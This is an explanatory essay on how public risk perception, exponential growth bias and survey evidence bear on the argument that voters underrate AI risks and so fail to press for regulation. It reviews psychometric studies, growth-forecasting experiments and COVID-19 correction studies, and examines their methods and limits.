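# How public risk perception shapes support for governing slow-building and exponential AI risks

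## The argument from misperceived risk to weak governance

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a danger is, together with the feeling it arouses. Psychologists began to study it systematically in the 1970s by asking people to rate hazards such as nuclear power and commercial aviation. Researchers have since extended the work to vaccines, climate change and artificial intelligence. The psychologist Paul Slovic assumed in *Perception of risk* (1987) that people who promote and regulate safety need to understand how the public thinks about danger, because well-meant policies may otherwise fail.

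Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future (existential risk from AI), and they want governments to regulate the companies that build it. Their warnings have had a great deal of press coverage, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the warnings have failed to mobilise the public, in large part because of human psychology. They write as advocates looking for more effective messages, though their reasoning is common well beyond their paper.

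### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People misjudge threats that are distant, gradual or compounding.
2. The misjudgement lowers the risk they perceive.
3. Perceived risk drives support for policy.
4. Public support changes what governments do.

If all four hold, governments will regulate advanced AI too weakly or too late, because voters do not see the danger coming and so do not ask for protection.

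Trippenbach and colleagues support the first two premises mainly with exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compounding growth by treating it as closer to linear. Their example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and each advance hastens the next. They argue that readers with no intuitive grasp of such growth find the scenario unrealistic and dismiss it. They add that people avoid reminders of death and engage poorly with dangers outside their own experience. For the last premise, they draw on long-standing political science research on how democratic governments respond to public opinion. The growth-bias experiments they cite were not about AI, so their claim that the bias explains how people react to AI scenarios is an inference.

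Any one of the premises could be false while the others are true. Someone might not know how fast AI is improving and still be terrified of it because of films they have seen. Someone else might think AI is very dangerous but oppose a new regulator because they distrust the government that would run it. And a large majority might want a law that the legislature never debates.

The second premise also claims that people's error leads them to underrate the danger, but people can misjudge a danger by overrating it too. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why risks that experts assess as minor often cause strong public concern. The argument therefore needs evidence both that people misjudge compounding growth and that this error leaves them less worried than they would otherwise be.

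### Worry, support and salience

Policy support is stated approval of a specific government measure, as distinct from worry about the danger it addresses. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important. Pollsters measure risk perception, policy support and salience with different questions. "How concerned are you that humans could lose control of AI?" measures risk perception, while "Should the law require safety tests before a company releases a new model?" measures policy support. To measure salience, pollsters ask respondents to name or rank the main problems facing the country and see whether AI comes up.

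People can worry about AI and support regulating it without treating it as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about loss of control over AI, and they cite research showing broad public support for strong regulation. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. One respondent might worry about AI and support mandatory safety tests but choose her candidate on jobs and the cost of housing. AI has low salience for her, so a politician who voted against the tests would not lose her vote. Trippenbach and colleagues emphasize salience because, they argue, elites and institutions mostly decide the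 outcome on issues that rank low with the public.

The 60% figure casts doubt on the second premise, because if most people are already concerned, a failure to perceive the risk can hardly explain weak regulation on its own. A defender of the argument could reply that people may say they are concerned without being very worried, and that the same paper reports that the public thinks catastrophic outcomes from AI are unlikely. The two findings are compatible, because how likely people think an outcome is, how severe they think it would be, and how much they worry about it can vary separately.

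Well before ChatGPT's release, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 Americans to rate the likelihood and impact of 15 "global risks", defined as uncertain events that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population (*Appendix B*). Respondents gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, the joint lowest of the 15, compared with 69% for natural disasters (*Appendix C*). They also rated its impact second lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that AI has low salience. But the ratings measure risk perception, which is easy to confuse with salience, even for people who define both carefully. A person could rate a danger as both likely and severe and still leave it off a list of national priorities.

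### Dread and unfamiliarity

Engineers define risk roughly as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Using a method known as the psychometric paradigm, Slovic and his co-workers found that the public also considers other factors. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that early researchers had respondents rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether exposure is voluntary, whether the effect is immediate, whether scientists understand the risk, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once. Researchers using this method also ask respondents how strictly they would like each hazard regulated, so the results are relevant to the third premise too.

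The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds which ratings rise and fall together, and identified two main clusters. The first is dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The second is unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk." It describes hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood, with delayed effects. Some analyses, such as *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, add the number of people exposed as a third dimension. Researchers can plot hazards on a map using the first two dimensions as axes.

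Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, placed AI on such a map. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on five dread scales and four unfamiliarity scales. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity; malware, phishing and identity theft scored high on dread but were familiar. Yet when the same workers rated the overall risk of each hazard, they placed generative AI among the least risky, along with ordinary internet browsing. The questionnaire described generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, so these ratings are weak evidence of how people perceive the risk of extinction or loss of control. The study also compared AI only with other digital hazards, not with hazards such as nuclear power or pandemics.

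The first two premises predict that people will neglect a novel, opaque technology with delayed effects, but the usual reading of the psychometric work suggests that it should alarm them. Delayed and hard-to-observe effects are part of what makes a hazard unfamiliar, and on this reading unfamiliar hazards frighten people more. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* tells journalists that fear grows when a risk is hard to understand, and grows further when it is invisible. The Italian data do not really settle the matter, since Carbone and colleagues found that overall riskiness was associated with dread for every hazard but only weakly with unfamiliarity.

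The map of risk perception based on dread and unfamiliarity is also less firm than its popularity suggests. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine scales. One dimension, close to dread, accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings, and the second did not match unfamiliarity cleanly. They finished collecting ratings in October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, so the AI ratings come from a public that had barely used the technology. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports something similar for COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines. In half of the cases, ratings of control and voluntariness formed a third dimension. A hazard's position on the map can also change. Respondents in the original studies rated vaccinations as less dreaded and less unknown,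 but Wong and Yang (2023), in *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines*, found that Americans had since shifted toward seeing them as more dreaded and more unknown.

Many AI studies use different questions. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024), for instance, compares how the public and academic experts rate the risk, benefit and overall value of AI. People who find a technology useful usually also judge it safer, so a low risk rating for AI may partly reflect that the respondent likes using it.

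None of the nine classic scales measures whether a danger is growing, or how fast. They cover delay, newness and the number of people killed at once. A study that uses them can show that people dread AI, but not whether people misjudge a compounding threat.

### Three shapes of danger

"Distant" describes when a harm will occur, while "gradual" and "compounding" describe how it develops. A sudden catastrophe may be fifty years off, and a gradual harm may have begun last week. The made-up figures below show the total harm by the end of each year, in arbitrary units, for three dangers that all reach about 1,000 in year ten.

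| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow-building | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |

A sudden danger causes no observable harm until it strikes. A slow-building risk accumulates in small steps, with no single moment of disaster. If its harm builds evenly over ten years, half the damage is done by year five, but no year looks worse than the last. An exponential risk grows by a roughly constant proportion in each period, so it doubles at regular intervals. If its total harm doubles every year, it has done about 3% of its year-ten harm by year five. An observer who saw the total rise from 16 to 32 in year five and expected another 16 each year would predict 112 for year ten, about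 a ninth of the true figure of 1,024.

Exponential growth can be slow. At a growth rate *r* per period, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *r*) periods, so a quantity growing 100% a year doubles in one year, while one growing 7% a year takes a little over ten. Early on, an exponential danger is hard to tell from a slow-building one.

Slow-building and exponential risks call for different psychological explanations. Nieman Reports notes that people tend to fear events that kill many at once, such as plane crashes, more than heart disease, which kills far more people but one at a time. This example contrasts sudden harm with slow-building harm, and it doesn't show how people respond to exponential growth.

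A single AI scenario may combine all three. Suppose AI systems help to build better AI systems, so that their abilities compound, while companies and ministries hand routine decisions over to them one at a time. Then a system that people can no longer correct does something disastrous. Capability grows exponentially, dependence builds slowly and the harm is sudden. Someone who understood the exponential growth perfectly might still not notice the dependence, and a pollster who asked about "the risk of AI" would not learn which part the respondent had in mind.

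### How to read a survey experiment

Most of the evidence on the middle premises comes from surveys, and an ordinary survey cannot show whether one attitude causes another. If people who fear AI also favour regulating it, the fear may produce the support, or a general distrust of technology companies may produce both. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, which questioned each worker only once.

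A survey experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning respondents to different texts. Zhang and Dafoe ran one on military AI. The control group read no persuasive message, a second group read a nationalist message, a third read a warning about the risks of an arms race, and a fourth read an appeal to common humanity. Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Each respondent was equally likely to be placed in any group (*Appendix B*), so the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics and other characteristics. Any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the texts.

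The groups also have to stay comparable. If an alarming message made more people answer "don't know", those who still gave an opinion would no longer resemble the control group. In the check reported in *Appendix C*, the share who gave no opinion was between 12% and 15% in every group.

Effect size is how much the treatment changed people's answers. Researchers report it in percentage points or in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers normally vary. If 50% of the control group and 54% of the treated group support a law, the effect is four points. Larger experiments can detect smaller effects. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about six points either way, so a real four-point effect could easily go undetected. With 5,000 in each group, the margin falls to about two points. A null result from a small experiment is therefore much weaker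 evidence against an effect than one from a large experiment.

Dividing an experiment into more conditions leaves fewer respondents in each. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) documents an experiment on 635 Chinese adults that crossed two kinds of AI risk, visible and invisible, with six sources of information, leaving about 53 people in each of the twelve combinations. The overall comparison of visible with invisible risks still has roughly 300 people in each group.

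Researchers who measure many outcomes can usually find one that moved, even if only by chance. With 13 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 49%, which is why Zhang and Dafoe used a much stricter threshold when they made 13 comparisons. Preregistration guards against this problem by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, so readers can tell a prediction from a chance finding. Hoes and Gilardi, whose work Neuroscience News covers, preregistered three survey experiments on AI risk messages with 10,800 participants in all.

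Effects also shrink when they pass through several steps. Suppose a lesson on exponential growth raised perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived risk raised policy support by 0.3 standard deviations. By changing perceived risk, the lesson would raise support by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would probably be too small to detect in a modest-sized experiment. Researchers could also credit perceived risk with an effect it didn't have. If a text raises both worry and support, the worry may not have caused the support, since the text may also have contained a good argument for the policy.

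People who express support for a policy in a survey also may not act on it. Ticking "strongly support" takes almost no effort, whereas writing to a representative takes an evening, and changing one's vote means giving up something else. Carbone and colleagues found that one cluster of workers had medium-to-high dread of digital threats but reported the fewest protective habits in the sample, though that finding also relies on self-reports. The fourth premise, that public support changes what governments do, is even harder to test. Researchers can randomly assign what a voter reads, but to test this premise they have to compare records of opinion with records of legislation, without any random assignment.

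## How people misjudge exponential growth

The first premise covers distant, gradual and compounding threats. Researchers can check people's forecasts of compounding threats against a right answer, because anyone who knows the starting quantity and the growth rate can calculate the later quantity. People with exponential growth bias know that the quantity is rising but expect it to rise by roughly the same amount in each period.

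Mistaking exponential growth for linear growth hardly matters over short periods. If an outbreak grows by 9% a day, a straight-line forecast is about 2% too low after three days, 20% too low after ten and 72% too low after thirty. Someone could make this mistake in small everyday calculations for years without noticing.

### How much of the growth people compound

The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, proposed a way to put a number on the bias. In their model, a person believes that a quantity will grow over several periods by the factor

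perceived growth = ∏(1 + α*i*) + Σ(1 − α)*i*

Here *i* is the growth rate in each period, written as a decimal. The sign ∏ means to multiply the terms for all the periods together, and Σ means to add them. The person compounds a share α of the growth and treats the rest as simple interest, a flat addition in each period that earns no growth of its own.

With α = 1, the sum disappears, leaving the correct answer. With α = 0, the product is 1, so the person adds up the growth rates and gets a straight line. Levy and Tasoff paid people for accurate answers and estimated that about a third of a representative US sample were fully biased, with α = 0.

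Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave Swiss university students a problem that shows what a middling α looks like. A country has 974 infections, and the number grows by 9% a day. The students had to estimate by intuition, without a calculator, how many people would be infected in 30 days.

- The correct answer is 974 × 1.09³⁰, or about 13,000.
- Straight-line thinking adds 9% of 974, about 88 cases, on each of the 30 days and arrives at about 3,600.
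- The median student answered 5,000.

An answer of 5,000 means growth by a factor of 5.13. Setting α to 0.5 in the formula gives 1.045³⁰ + 30 × 0.045 = 3.75 + 1.35 = 5.10, or just under 5,000 cases. So the median student answered as if she compounded about half of the growth. She expected the outbreak to take 30 days to reach a size it would actually reach on day 19.

The estimate of 0.5 for these students depends on both the question and the formula. Schonger and Sele also asked them about an outbreak growing by 26% a day, which takes 974 cases to about a million in 30 days. The median answer was 15,000, which fits an α of about 0.3. Schonger and Sele describe Levy and Tasoff's model as a weighted average of the correct answer and the straight-line answer. That is a different equation, and with it the earlier median of 5,000 implies an α of only about 0.15. Estimates of α from two papers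 are comparable only if both used the same equation.

Both versions are what economists call "as-if" models. They predict people's answers but aren't meant to describe how people reach them. A law student could give the predicted answer without halving the growth rate and raising 1.045 to the thirtieth power. She may have started from a straight line and increased her estimate because she remembered that epidemics speed up.

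Not understanding compounding is also different from being unable to calculate it in one's head. A student could understand the principle and still have no idea what 1.09³⁰ comes to. Experiments that forbid calculators capture both problems. The distinction matters for public opinion because help with arithmetic would fix only the second.

### Growth rates, doubling times and days gained

Schonger and Sele described the same outbreaks to half of these students using doubling times instead of daily growth rates. One group read that infections grew by 9% or 26% a day, while the other read that they doubled every eight days or every three, which is equivalent apart from rounding. Each student also estimated how many infections the country would avoid in 30 days if hand-washing and social distancing slowed growth from the faster rate to the slower one.

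| Question | Correct answer | Median, given growth rates | Too low | Median, given doubling times | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slower growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases after 30 days, faster growth | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 90% | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 82,000 | 87% |

At the slower rate, giving students doubling times removed the bias, at least for the group as a whole. Only 41% guessed too low, whereas about half would if errors were equally likely in either direction, and the median guess was slightly too high. At the faster rate, doubling times helped a great deal, but most answers were still too low even though the calculation had become fairly easy. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, which turn 1,000 into about a million. The median answer was 256,000, which is what eight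 doublings would produce.

People can convert a growth rate into an approximate doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. Growth of 9% a day, for example, means doubling about every eight days. Schonger and Sele recommend teaching this method, known as the rule of 72.

The bottom row of the table comes closest to a policy question, because a government facing an exponential risk usually has to decide whether slowing it is worthwhile. The number of cases avoided is the faster forecast minus the slower one, but students who were asked about slowing first typically estimated a benefit far smaller than the difference between their own forecasts. In Schonger and Sele's regression, a student whose two forecasts differed by 10,000 cases would estimate the benefit at about 3,700 cases when working with growth rates and 1,400 when working with doubling times. When students made the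 two forecasts first, the figures rose to 6,900 and 8,100. The students seem to have had much of the information they needed but not to have used it until the order of the questions prompted them to.

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) also reports results from two more groups in the same experiment, which had 459 students in total. These groups estimated how much time the measures would gain before the country reached a million cases. The correct answer is about 50 days. The median answer was 60 days among students given growth rates and exactly 50 among those given doubling times. Only 44% and 36% of them, respectively, underestimated the benefit, compared with 94% and 87% when the question was about cases.

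This is a large effect for a change of wording, but guesses about time have less room to go wrong. Someone who guesses 60 days when the answer is 50 is off by a fifth, while someone who guesses 8,600 cases when the answer is 985,000 is off by a factor of more than a hundred. The share of students who guessed too low shows the direction of a group's errors but not much about their size. For a campaigner or a health ministry, the direction may be what matters. Most people can judge the size of a claim like "These measures gain us seven weeks" without systematically underestimating it.

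Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. Schonger and Sele asked them how they thought the other participants had answered the question about faster growth. Of those who had forecast case numbers, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group believed that most others had guessed too low, yet most of them had guessed too low themselves. Perhaps each thought she was the exception, or had already raised her answer without knowing how much further to go. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) tested whether people understood their own errors by offering to sell them help with the arithmetic. The amount participants would pay was hardly related to how much the help would have improved their answers, so they seem not to have known where their errors came from.

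Some lessons on exponential growth have partly reduced the bias, while others, including a simple graphical lesson that Levy and Tasoff tried, had almost no effect. It is a separate question whether people who learn to recognize exponential growth become more willing to support action.

The students in the Swiss experiment had more reason than usual to answer correctly, because they took part on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Swiss schools and non-essential shops were closed and exponential growth was in the news every day. But they received a flat fee of ten francs, which didn't reward accuracy, and Schonger and Sele had excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering.

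### The 1975 experiments and the case against them

Most papers on the bias trace it to *Misperception of exponential growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975). Participants in that study saw a short series of numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, which might stand for pollution in successive years, and had to continue it. Each number in this series is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps after 148 it reaches about 22,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that two-thirds of participants often gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value.

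They also fitted a model, which Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) later summarised in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. In this model, people take account of only a fraction of the exponent, typically less than a fifth, and partly compensate by scaling the whole forecast upward. To someone who takes account of a fifth of the exponent, a series that multiplies by 2.7 at each step seems to multiply by 1.22.

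Later research looked for ways of presenting growth that would make it easier to see. Wagenaar and Timmers found that giving people more points in the series did not help. In their 1979 pond-and-duckweed experiments, they asked participants to judge, without numbers, how a water plant would spread across a pond, and participants still underestimated the growth.

Presenting exponential growth as a falling quantity worked much better. Rising population density, for instance, can be shown as a shrinking area of land per person. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), this made the error considerably smaller with both numbers and graphs, and about a quarter of participants in the numerical version gave the statistically correct continuation. Timmers and Wagenaar argued that continuing a rising series is so hard that nearly everyone fails,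 while a falling series is easy enough for the more able participants to succeed. It may also help that anyone who extends a falling curve as a straight line soon gets a negative number and can see that it must be wrong.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, re-examined Wagenaar and Sagaria's foundational study and judged it "seriously flawed", although researchers increasingly cite it. Hamann treats the case as an example of how easily experienced researchers themselves underestimate exponential dynamics, and blames later authors for repeating the errors instead of checking the original.

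Series-continuation tasks also have a weakness even when experimenters make no mistakes, because five numbers do not determine a sixth. A participant who sees a pollution index climb from 3 to 148 may recognise the pattern and still doubt that it will rise another 150-fold, because factories run out of fuel and governments intervene. Her low forecast would then count as a failure to understand exponential growth, even though it reflects a sensible view about pollution.

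The finding that people underestimate exponential growth holds up. Schonger and Sele told their students the growth rate, so there was nothing to infer and only one right answer, and most students still guessed too low. Levy and Tasoff found the bias with a different method in a different population. The figures from the 1975 study have much weaker support, including the claim that people use less than a fifth of the exponent. Timmers and Wagenaar's experiment doesn't independently confirm them, because it reused the same number series and would share any fault in it.

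People also misjudged exponential growth during a real outbreak. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked participants to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. These days had already passed, so participants did not have to guess what governments might do next. Their average estimates followed an almost straight line and understated the growth over the period by about 46%.

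The same participants overestimated the number of cases on the first three days and underestimated it only on the last two. Someone who treats exponential growth as linear can be too worried at the beginning and not worried enough later, so whether this bias lowers perceived risk depends partly on when people are surveyed.

Wagenaar and Timmers divided prediction into two stages. A person first has to notice what kind of pattern a series follows, including whether it is speeding up, and then has to continue it. Students who read "grows by 9% a day" can skip the first stage. Members of the public who follow AI through news stories and occasional chatbot use are given no growth rate, so they may go wrong at the first stage by failing to notice any acceleration. Laboratory experiments that state the growth rate don't measure how often that happens.

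### Linear and logarithmic graphs

Graphs seem an obvious way to help people judge exponential growth, and newspapers printed many of them during the pandemic, some on a linear scale and others on a logarithmic one. Equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts on a linear scale (200, 400, 600) and equal multiples on a logarithmic scale (10, 100, 1,000). Exponential growth therefore appears as an upward-bending curve on a linear scale and as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

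Researchers have disagreed about whether linear or logarithmic scales mislead people more. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier teams had reached opposite results because they set different tasks. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, they showed 95 Lithuanian students a chart of invented daily COVID-19 cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, using a linear scale for some students and a logarithmic one for the rest.

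Students read the linear chart much more accurately than the logarithmic one. Asked how many cases Spain had on day six, 86% of students with the linear chart picked the right answer, against 42% with the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic chart, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300, but many students chose 500. Asked in which of two periods Spain's daily cases rose more, 95% were right with the linear chart and 42% with the logarithmic one. About half of the logarithmic group thought the two increases were the same.

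The logarithmic chart had the advantage instead when students had to predict whether Czech cases were more likely to follow Spain's steep path or Finland's shallow one. With that chart, 96% correctly chose Spain, compared with 60% using the linear chart, on which the early part of the Czech curve looked deceptively flat. On the last question, neither group accurately forecast the number of Czech cases on day ten. Students with the linear chart guessed too low, and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high.

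A logarithmic chart can stop people from underestimating growth without making their estimates accurate, and it leaves many of them unable to say how large the problem is today. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' explanation only partly fits the older disagreement. One of the studies they review found that people with logarithmic charts had more trouble with both predictions and reading, which does not fit a simple division between the two tasks.

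A short lesson reduced the difficulties with both kinds of chart. Half of the students were studying computer science and half foreign languages. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups before the lesson, but the computer science students learned more from it. Each group had fewer than 50 students, split between two charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate initial difference. Earlier studies also disagree about whether mathematical knowledge reduces the bias, with one team finding that it does and Wagenaar and Sagaria finding that it does not.

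### Whether policymakers share the bias

If training only sometimes protects against the bias, officials may judge exponential growth no better than voters do. The legal scholars Doron Teichman and Eyal Zamir argue that policymakers share the bias and that it affects how they respond to exponential threats. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a 2022 protocol for a systematic review, takes a similar view, citing findings of the bias among people with advanced mathematical education and noting that some heads of state failed to respond to COVID-19 or played down its spread in the early phases. Schonger and Sele, whose participants most often studied law, medicine or architecture, note that such people might one day hold elected office, sit as judges or work in hospitals.

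None of this research tested policymakers. The students had a median age of 23 and no one to advise them. A president could close schools three weeks late because he or she misread the curve, but the same delay could also occur if the president read it correctly and feared the economic damage, distrusted the early data or hoped that another country's outbreak would stay there.

Officials also have access to calculators and epidemiologists, which participants in the experiments did not, so a health minister does not need to estimate 1.26³⁰ by intuition. The bias could still do harm earlier, while cases are few and the rise looks gentle, because that is when somebody has to decide whether to model the problem. Schonger and Sele warn about a related misconception, that exponential growth is always fast, which can lead people to dismiss a slow start as harmless.

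If Teichman and Zamir are right, the bias could delay regulation even without affecting public opinion. A government that failed to foresee an exponential risk would act late even if voters were already alarmed, and teaching the public to estimate exponential growth correctly would not remove that cause of delay.

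## Whether correcting the error raises support for action

If people are too relaxed about a threat because they misjudge its growth, correcting the misjudgement should make them more willing to act. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test this on a threat that was growing at the time.

### Two corrections in March 2020

Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran the three studies in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* in the second half of March 2020. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, participants underestimated how fast cases had recently grown, and conservatives did so more than liberals. Conservatives' estimates were higher than liberals' for the first three days but rose less steeply after that.

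In the second study, before asking for estimates, the researchers told a randomly chosen group in three sentences that the virus spreads faster each day, that many people wrongly imagine a steady pace, and that the number of US patients kept doubling every three days. This correction made the group's estimates curve upward more, though still not enough. The group also supported social distancing more than the control group did (p = 0.019, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the correction had no effect).

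Besides explaining the error, the correction told people that cases were doubling every three days. Those who hadn't known this may have supported distancing only because the news frightened them. The third study avoids this problem because everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group forecast the total 15 days ahead in a single step, while the other first estimated it at four intermediate dates, three days apart. Starting from 100,000 cases, the correct estimates would be 200,000, 400,000, 800,000 and 1.6 million, then 3.2 million on the last day. The group that worked in steps gave final forecasts 173% higher on average and supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024).

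Neither result is very strong alone. If the true effects were as large as the observed ones, an identical repeat of either study would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about 60 to 65% of the time. Together they are more convincing, because chance alone would be very unlikely to produce two results this strong in the same direction. But the article reports only p-values for the rise in support, not its size, so readers can't tell whether the corrections persuaded many opponents or moved everyone slightly.

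Lammers and colleagues also report that the higher forecasts statistically accounted for the higher support in the third study (p = 0.011). But they randomised only the steps and not the forecasts, so writing down a series of ever larger numbers might have raised support by unsettling people, whatever they finally predicted.

### The German replication

In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) adapted the third study for political science students in Germany in November 2020. They expected less bias than in the American sample because most of the students had recently studied mathematics at school and politicians had been talking about exponential spread for months.

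All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 three days later. They then estimated the total for 9 April without a calculator. A randomly chosen group also learned that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and could write down intermediate figures. This group's average estimate was 142% higher than the control group's.

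The students then rated four measures on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who had received the help rated contact restrictions, such as limiting gatherings to two households, about 0.8 points higher. The help made almost no difference to ratings of restaurant closures and compulsory masks, and the small rise for hybrid teaching could have been due to chance.

The 0.8 points amount to about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a few lines of text. However, Jäckle and Ettensperger analysed only 124 students, and in a sample that small a difference must be roughly 0.35 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A study of this size would therefore either miss a modest effect or exaggerate it. They also tested four measures separately, and a common correction for this divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125. The result for contact restrictions was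 just above that threshold on one test (p = 0.013) and further above it on another (p = 0.037).

They explain the uneven results by noting that it is easy to see how meeting fewer people slows a virus, while the effect of closing restaurants is less obvious and masks were already widely accepted. If they are right, understanding growth raises support mainly for measures that people can easily connect to it.

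Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-analysed the American data and concluded that 10 to 15% of participants had probably not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. An estimate of cases can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so careless answers tend to raise the average, which makes the 173% figure less reliable. Carelessness or confusion was also common in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022), which used the same website. In its first study, 400 of 1,198 participants gave impossible forecasts, such as a fall in the cumulative number of cases.

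### A four-country survey

Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about teaching people arithmetic. In April and May 2020 they surveyed 991 people in Chile, 1,500 in China, 775 in Italy and 3,614 in the United States. They asked how long flu would take to infect everyone in a city of a million people. In their scenario, one person catches it and infects two others on the first day, and after that each infected person infects an average of two more a day. The researchers counted "three weeks" as correct.

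| Country | Chose "three weeks" | How these respondents differed from those who chose "two months" | How more fearful respondents differed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 14% | No clear difference in precautions | No clear difference in precautions |
| China | 17.5% | Less willing to take all four precautions | More willing to take three of the four |
| Italy | 22.1% | No clear difference in precautions | More willing to take all four |
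| United States | 13.3% | More wary of lifting restrictions | Much more wary, and more supportive of stay-at-home orders |

Podkul and colleagues conclude that health campaigns should appeal to emotion rather than explain growth rates. Fear generally predicted willingness to take precautions better than understanding growth rates did. In Italy, respondents who were more "horrified" by COVID-19 than the typical Italian put their chance of wearing a mask 11 percentage points higher than other respondents did.

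But the growth question was a poor measure of understanding. It offered seven answers, so random guessing would lead about 14% of people to choose the correct one, "three weeks". The shares in Chile and the United States were no higher than that. If many of the people who answered correctly had guessed, the survey would show little connection between correct answers and precautions, even if understanding affected whether people took them.

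"Three weeks" is also debatable as the correct answer. The infection takes about 19 days to reach the whole city if each person infects two others on one day only. If everyone keeps infecting two people every day, as the question seems to state, the number of infected people triples daily and passes a million on day 13. "Two weeks" is then the better answer, and respondents who worked it out were put in the wrong group.

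Only the American survey asked about support for policy, which is the subject of the third premise. In the other three countries, respondents rated how likely they were, without any order from the authorities, to wear a mask, avoid crowds, keep children home from school and avoid hospitals. The American results lean against the paper's overall conclusion. Americans who chose "three weeks" had about 1.8 times the odds of supporting stay-at-home orders compared with those who chose "two months", though the difference was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Worry was a stronger predictor. Americans who worried that they or their family might catch the virus had more than four times the odds of supporting the orders.

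The American survey is also relevant to the second premise, that misjudging growth lowers perceived risk. Podkul and colleagues checked whether answers to the growth question predicted worry and found no clear relationship. Understanding growth may therefore increase support without increasing worry. A person can calmly favour an early lockdown because she sees that it would prevent far more cases than a later one.

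### Weak links and a reversal

Fansher and colleagues asked Americans to forecast the number of US COVID-19 cases and to report how well they were keeping their distance from others. In late March 2020, people with higher forecasts reported slightly more distancing, with rank correlations of 0.06 to 0.09. In a random pair of participants, the one with the higher forecast would report more distancing only about 54% of the time.

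By 7 April even this link had disappeared, including among the 399 people who took part both times. In the meantime, many states had begun ordering residents to stay at home, and people's own forecasts make less difference to what they do under such orders.

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, offer more encouraging evidence. They reduced the bias by showing people earlier case counts as raw numbers instead of a graph, and argue that communicating risk this way could improve compliance. Fansher and colleagues describe the study's evidence on compliance as an association, so it does not show that reducing the bias changed behaviour.

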